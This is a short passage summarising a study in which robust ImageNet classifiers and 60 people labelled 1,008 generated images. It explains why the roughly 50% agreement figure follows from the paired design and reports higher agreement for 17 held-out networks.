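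Robust networks also disagree with people about images that are not slightly altered photographs. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to create 1,008 pictures that pairs of robust ImageNet networks assigned to different classes. They then asked 60 people to choose between the two classes for each picture. Each of the four networks agreed with individual people about half the time (48.6% to 51.3%), while the majority view of the other participants predicted a person's choices with at least 85% accuracy.

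The figure of about half results largely from the design. The two networks in a pair always give opposite answers, so exactly one of them agrees with any given person, and the average over all the networks has to be 50%. Reznik and colleagues provide better evidence with 17 other robust networks that were not used to create the pictures. These agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.
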